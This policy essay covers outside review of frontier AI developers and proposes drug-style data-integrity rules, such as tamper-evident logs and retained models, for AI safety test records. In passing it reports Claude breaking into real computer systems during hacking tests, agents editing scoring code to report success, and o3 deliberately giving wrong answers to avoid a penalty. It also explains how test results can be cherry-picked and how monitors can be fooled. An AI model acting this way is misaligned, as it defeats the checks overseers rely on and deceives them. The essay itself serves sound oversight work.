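Critics told NPR that OpenAI had promised much more (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen.

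The restriction on conversations seems the most serious. Employees exposed the frauds at Ranbaxy and Cetero, and an employee with a similar worry about safety tests is unlikely to raise it through a process the employer runs. The ban on publishing results about internal models also matters, because those models are often the most capable.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, they have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke their access. METR itself disclosed the ties, and its published findings suggest that they have not made it lenient. But Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, which undermines Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because a supervisor can order a bank to change something, while METR can only publish a report or leave.

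### What METR concluded

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. It has tended to agree that the risk was low but has criticized the reports' arguments.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophe as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

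This support is uncomfortable to rely on because the company's next model will be more capable. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, before METR had its new access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

For the next, more in-depth assessment, METR's evaluators spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs, and held some fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October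 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing a shortcut could speed up the race that worries METR. But readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion. They can at least see that something is missing, because METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

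### Mistakes, omissions and disputes

No proven case of a frontier AI developer fabricating safety data is publicly known, but outsiders have seldom had the records they would need to find one. Before 1989, FDA reviewers also had little sign of how much was wrong with the drug applications they reviewed.

The documented faults are of other kinds. Most of the examples below concern Anthropic, probably because it has published so much and let METR read more. The examples are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals.

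Anthropic's February 2026 report used a staff survey to argue that the company's models were far from automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had mistakenly counted a missing answer to one question as a negative one. METR thought the survey was too small to provide much evidence either way, and concluded that the report did not support its claim of very low risk. METR still agreed with that claim because of evidence that came out later.

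Another was an incomplete search. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real computer systems during three hacking tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but someone had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while gathering files for METR. The request for data exposed the gap before METR read anything, much as some authors found errors in their own manuscripts when the journal *Anaesthesia* asked for their spreadsheets.

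Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out. No team of people could read that many, but Claude may tend to excuse the same behaviour it shows in the tests.

Anthropic has disclosed faults in training too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from the August report, including direct training on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure. This could damage later safety evidence, because monitors use that reasoning to detect bad intentions, and a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well.

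The hardest cases concern what a report emphasizes. The public August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public sentence was not false, since it matched the company's best estimate, but it left out the doubt that readers would most have wanted to know about.

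Anthropic had a similar dispute over a letter to Congress that called the break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei accepted the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but not everything it did there. If Anthropic's staff sincerely and reasonably believed the claim, SB 53's good-faith exemption would probably protect it, even if it was wrong.

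## Applying drug data rules to AI safety test records

In the invented test described earlier, a model broke a restriction in 6 of 400 simulated office tasks, and its developer reported a violation rate of 1.5%. A drug inspector would check such a figure against the original records. AI test records are almost entirely digital, so a developer could keep all of them at little cost, although no American law requires it to.

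### The office test under ALCOA+

The table below applies the ALCOA+ standard to this test. A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and changing any character in the file changes the code.

| Part of the record | What the developer should keep | How someone could distort the result | ALCOA+ terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The fingerprint of the exact model, and a list of active safeguards | Test a more cautious version than the one on sale | Original, accurate |
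| Prompts | Everything the model received, including standing instructions | Add a reminder to respect restrictions | Original, complete |
| Tools | The programs the model could use, and what they returned | Remove the tool that causes most violations | Complete |
| Settings | Randomness, time limit and length limit | Cut runs off before most violations happen | Accurate |
| Runs | Every run, including crashed, cancelled and discarded ones | Repeat the test and keep the best run | Complete |
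| Grader | Its version, its instructions and the reason for each decision | Switch to a lenient grader after seeing the results | Attributable, traceable |
| Human edits | The old and new scores, the editor's name and the reason | Recheck the violations but not the clean runs | Attributable, traceable |
| Exclusions | Each excluded run, and a rule written before the test | Call a violation a software fault | Complete, accurate |
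| Time stamps | Start and end times from a clock that staff cannot change | Write the test plan afterwards and backdate it | Contemporaneous, consistent |
| Reported score | The calculation, starting from individual runs | Leave some runs out of the total | Accurate, traceable |

The records must also be legible, enduring and available. Legibility is difficult because one run can take thousands of steps, and nobody can closely read 400 transcripts of that length.

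Much of the necessary software exists. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a free program, Inspect, which writes a log for every test. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log contains the settings, each task's input, output and score, and the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processed. Failed and interrupted runs also leave logs, and a retry creates a new file. When someone edits a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old score along with the editor's name and reason. The exclusion command described in UK AISI's *inspect log* works the same way.

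A drug inspector would still object to parts of this. Inspect rewrites the log file in place after an exclusion, and the file format doesn't stop anyone from altering the file directly. Whoever excludes a task can enter any name as the author. By default, Inspect saves the raw exchange with the model only for the first few calls and for errors. These are reasonable choices for a research tool whose users want to learn about their own models, but an auditor would need a version that works even when the user is dishonest.

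Developers publish much less detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and developers gave none. These figures show how little readers can check, but they aren't evidence of poor record-keeping, since developers may well keep the settings in their own files.

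Full transcripts also show things that scores cannot. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that found the answers online and agents that changed the scoring code to report success. Errors can also make a model look worse than it is. A scoring bug led the evaluator METR to underestimate one Claude model by 16%. Kirgis and colleagues want logs to include the grader's input, instructions and decision, because the grader often causes the error.

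### Reporting the best of several runs

Suppose the developer has promised to release its model only if the violation rate is below 1%, which allows at most three violations in 400 tasks. The true rate is 1.5%, so an average run has six violations and the model should fail. But the count varies by chance, and the developer can run the whole test several times and report the best result.

| Complete runs | Average violations in the best run | Average reported rate | Chance that the best run passes |
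|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.5% | 15% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.2% | 28% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.8% | 55% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.6% | 80% |

A single run passes with probability 0.149, so the chance that at least one of k runs passes is 1 − (1 − 0.149)ᵏ. With ten runs, a model that breaks its restrictions 50% more often than the limit allows has about an 80% chance of passing at least once. If the developer instead combined five runs, it would have about 30 violations in 2,000 tasks. That rate is again 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 2.1%, and the model would fail.

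Rerunning only the failed tasks works even better. Each of the six violations has a 98.5% chance of disappearing on the second attempt, so all six disappear 91% of the time (0.985⁶). The developer could then publish 400 genuine transcripts with no violations. Someone at Able Laboratories did much the same with two tablets that had failed to dissolve properly.

These figures assume that the model is equally likely to fail each task. If it always fails the same six tasks, rerunning them will produce the same failures.

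In tests of dangerous abilities, the cautious choice is to report a model's best result from several attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, as a common measure. A developer that wants its model to look harmless would prefer the average or the worst attempt. Inspect can combine repeated runs by taking their average or maximum, among other methods. Either method is honest if the developer chose it before seeing the results, so an auditor needs to know when the developer chose.

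### A log that exposes repeated runs

An outsider can detect this kind of selection only with evidence of the runs that the developer left out. A log would need to work roughly like this:

1. Before the test, the developer writes down the tasks, the model's fingerprint, the number of runs, the grader, the exclusion rules and the pass mark. It gives a fingerprint of this plan to an outsider.
2. The software numbers each run and logs it before it starts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the general point that a log is demonstrably complete only if the system has to record each action before carrying it out.
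3. Each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who alters or deletes an entry breaks the chain.
4. The software regularly sends the latest fingerprint to the outsider. Without this step, a developer could delete a bad run and rebuild the whole chain.
5. The outsider compares the log with records that the company keeps for other purposes, such as computing use.

Some researchers already use parts of this design. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), each log records the version of the test code and whether someone had changed the code without saving the change. The release also lists the fingerprints of the logs, so a reader can confirm that the rules came before the results. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a public log that makes later deletions detectable.

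The comparison with computing records matters most, because a developer could copy the model to another machine and run the test there without the logging software. Drug laboratories have similarly run tests on instruments that were not connected to the main system. If the log shows one run of the office test, which uses 20 million tokens, but the company's servers processed 100 million tokens for that team, the other 80 million need an explanation. Inspectors used stock records in much this way to expose false batches in 1989. The method is weaker for AI tests, because a research team has many legitimate reasons to use a model, while a factory has few uses for a drum of raw material apart from making the drug.

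Writing a plan beforehand also protects less in AI safety testing than in a clinical trial. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that such a plan is useful because the data do not exist yet, whereas a researcher can question a released language model at any time and register a plan after seeing the answers. The remedy, as the title indicates, is to commit to the plan before the next model exists. A developer could still try the test on half-trained versions of that model, but outsiders could prevent this by keeping some tasks secret until the final version is ready.

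Special hardware can also protect test records. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran tests inside a secure part of a processor that the computer's owner cannot tamper with. The processor signs and publishes a statement of which model was tested, on which test, and what it scored. This keeps the model secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the developer. But the prototype used a small model and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on ordinary AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues think secure AI chips could reduce this to about five times the normal cost. The largest models need many chips working together, which the available secure hardware did not support. The signed statement also shows only that one run took place as described. Auditors could detect repeated runs only if the system published a record of every run that started.

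### What the other tools would mean for a developer

Retained copies would work better for AI than for pills. A developer would keep the tested model, the simulated office, the tools and the grader for, say, five years. Someone at Bolar could swap the capsules because one yellow powder looks much like another, but a swapped model would not match the fingerprint that the outsider holds. The auditor can also repeat the whole test. Suppose the developer reported zero violations and the auditor's rerun finds six. If both runs had the same true rate, all six violations would fall in the auditor's run only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). If five reruns find 30 violations, the probability that the developer's run would have none is 0.4%. The copies should probably stay at the company, under seal, because a storage site with every developer's models would attract thieves. A rerun may be impossible if the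 grader was another company's model and that company has since withdrawn it.

Unannounced access to logs would be much easier than an unannounced visit to a factory in India. An auditor with a read-only account could copy the log on any day, without giving the developer the three months that Ranbaxy had to prepare. However, logs can contain users' private data, trade secrets and instructions for attacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) suggests letting a few auditors read such material at the company's offices under strict confidentiality. Auditors also need to know where to look, as the seven inspections that missed Able's fraud showed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) notes that researchers still lack a standard way to analyse AI logs.

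Statistical screening has less data to draw on. Software could look for missing run numbers, time stamps out of order, or transcripts that the developer used for two different models. Reviewers would have to learn what innocent data look like, as they did with blood-level curves. For example, a model with its randomness turned off may give the same answer twice, and Inspect reuses completed tasks when someone retries an interrupted test. Comparing results from different laboratories is harder still. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and test had results from only one organisation. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half the cases. Different prompts and settings could explain many of these differences, so nearly all flags from such comparisons would be false alarms until developers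 report their settings.

Suspension of review, as under the FDA's Application Integrity Policy, would need some adaptation for AI. If a developer were proven to have falsified test records, a regulator could refuse to rely on any of the developer's own tests and require outsiders to test its next model, until an investigation had established how far the falsification went. This would work only if a law made release depend on the tests or large customers insisted on them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence.

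Executive certification would require the fewest resources of these tools. A chief executive who cannot check 400 transcripts can still sign a statement that the company ran the tests in the registered plan, that the log contains every run and that nobody under pressure to release the model could edit the scores. The more specific the statement, the harder it would be for the company to claim good faith later, so a general promise that the safety report is accurate would add little.

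Whistleblower rewards might be the most useful, because a colleague may know about a test that someone ran on an unlogged machine. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers but not payment. Protection alone may not persuade a researcher who owns valuable shares in the company, and the FDA's $250,000 limit on rewards would probably be too low to do so. A fixed payment would suit tips about unreleased models, as it would suit tips about pending drug applications.

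### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Digital tests are easy to repeat, which helps auditors but also developers who want to cheat. A bioequivalence study takes weeks and a few dozen volunteers, which limits how many attempts a company can make, whereas an AI developer may be able to repeat the office test overnight.

A larger difference is that AI companies often need no approval that a regulator could withhold. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) attributes the FDA's power to its ability to stop a company from selling a drug. The institute, a policy research group, found no similar power over AI companies and said that fines often become "a budget line" for rich technology firms. In the United States, the federal framework for testing frontier models is voluntary, and the government had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework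 for testing AI models remains hidden*. A federal task force on AI held its first official meeting on 15 October. Its leaders warned companies against "delayed notification" of incidents, but the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

AI tests also lack agreed endpoints, so nobody can say what violation rate in a simulated office would be safe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". The test itself may also produce the finding. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, changes to the test created false verdicts and then removed them, while the model stayed the same. These problems are a strong objection to a national pass mark but a weaker one to record rules, because an auditor can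 confirm that a developer followed its own plan without deciding whether the plan was any good.

Unlike a tablet, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should give wrong answers to physics questions because a high score would bring a penalty. A log of that test could meet every ALCOA+ requirement and still give a false picture of the model, as with the chemist who adds pure drug to the beaker. The closest precedent is Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mention in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test and cut pollution only then, and researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to compare test results with transcripts from real use. If the violation rate is 1.5% in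 the office test and 5% in real offices, the developer would need to explain the difference, whatever its test log contains.

AI agents now write many of the records because they write test code, run the tests and grade the results. "Attributable" therefore has to cover both the model that made an entry and the person who answers for it. A model under test must not be able to change its own log, since agents have already altered scoring code. People also need to check the AI grader. If it misses three violations in the office test, someone who reads 100 of the 394 transcripts it marked clean has about a 59% chance of finding at least one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a related policy that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

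Finally, a few large firms are harder to suspend than a small generic maker. Hospitals, banks and government departments build their work around a particular model, and a sudden suspension could leave them without it, as some hospitals were left without cisplatin. Still, in mid-2026 the US government forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and paused the launch of an OpenAI model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Those decisions were ad hoc, and a government might hesitate to do the same over missing test records. It would be easier to block the next model and leave existing ones in service, as the Application Integrity Policy does with drugs.

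### Proposals for an approval system, and the objections

Support for an AI regulator modelled on the FDA extends beyond the industry's critics. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable systems. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval process in October 2026.

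*Certified Safe* has the most detailed plan among these sources, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and on an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after passing. The plan starts before training partly because a company can use a dangerous model internally without selling it. The main difficulties *Certified Safe* lists include writing requirements that cover the real dangers and designing experiments that reliably test them.

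In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation, which they define as a system in which the government grants a licence partly or wholly on the basis of required experiments. They concluded that a simple copy would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, many of its possible harms are unknown, harm may spread from one system to another, and several companies may share responsibility for one product. They did not rule out approval altogether, and thought that governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation while tests improved. The difficulty of defining the product also affects test records, because a fingerprint identifies a model, but a developer can change the model's instructions and safeguards the day after the test.

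The AI Now Institute calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether to create a new agency. It thinks FDA-style review suits particular uses of AI better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the possible harms of a general-purpose model in advance. It also values the FDA for making companies produce knowledge about their drugs that they would not have produced otherwise. Its best argument for review before sale, given in *What Does the FDA Do?*, is that the manufacturer must prove its case, whereas enforcement after the fact leaves the hardest tasks to agencies with few resources.

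A middle course is private auditing with public supervision. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They describe the lowest as the peak of current practice and treat it as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. This limit matters because many clean audits preceded an FDA finding of fraud. Brundage and colleagues also propose an official body to audit the auditors, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

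Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later a condition of sale in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations article accepts the general idea but compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The article proposes paying for the safety standards with money from outside the industry. The AI Now Institute has a similar concern about the FDA's dependence on fees from drug companies.

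Reporting standards require less than drug data rules do. McCaslin and colleagues drew up 28 criteria for what reports on chemical and biological safety tests of AI models should include, such as the exact model version, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. A company can keep dangerous details out of its public report if an independent body sees them and confirms this in the report. Applying the criteria would expose many omissions, but they don't cover the evidence behind a report, so a report of invented results could meet all of them.

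Opponents think approval would do more harm than good. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, in an essay quoted by the AI Now Institute, call licensing and related proposals a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's departing AI adviser, said in July that there would be no FDA for AI. He argued that an agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow progress, PYMNTS reported. Slower progress is a real harm, and it could be a large one if a delayed model would have helped find a medicine or fix a security flaw. Others, such as Cotra, think it is too early even for audits.

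The concern that regulation can favor large firms is also well founded. The AI Now Institute calls the FDA a clear example of how regulation can hinder competition, and notes that Microsoft lobbied for AI licensing. A company with a large legal staff can wait for approval more easily than a start-up. Record-keeping rules are much less of a problem, because a start-up can use free logging software and lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California did by setting a revenue threshold.

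An approval system would also make fraud more tempting. A developer that fails a safety test today can usually publish the result and release the model anyway, so it has limited reason to fake a pass. If a failed test could keep a model worth billions off the market, the developer's staff would face the same pressure as a generic drug company with a failing study and a filing deadline. The Hatch-Waxman Act created that pressure in 1984, but Congress did not pass penalties for the resulting fraud until 1992. Governments that want an approval system for AI should therefore require complete logs, registered test plans and retained models before introducing one. These rules do not depend on an agreed pass mark, and they would produce the evidence governments need to set one.
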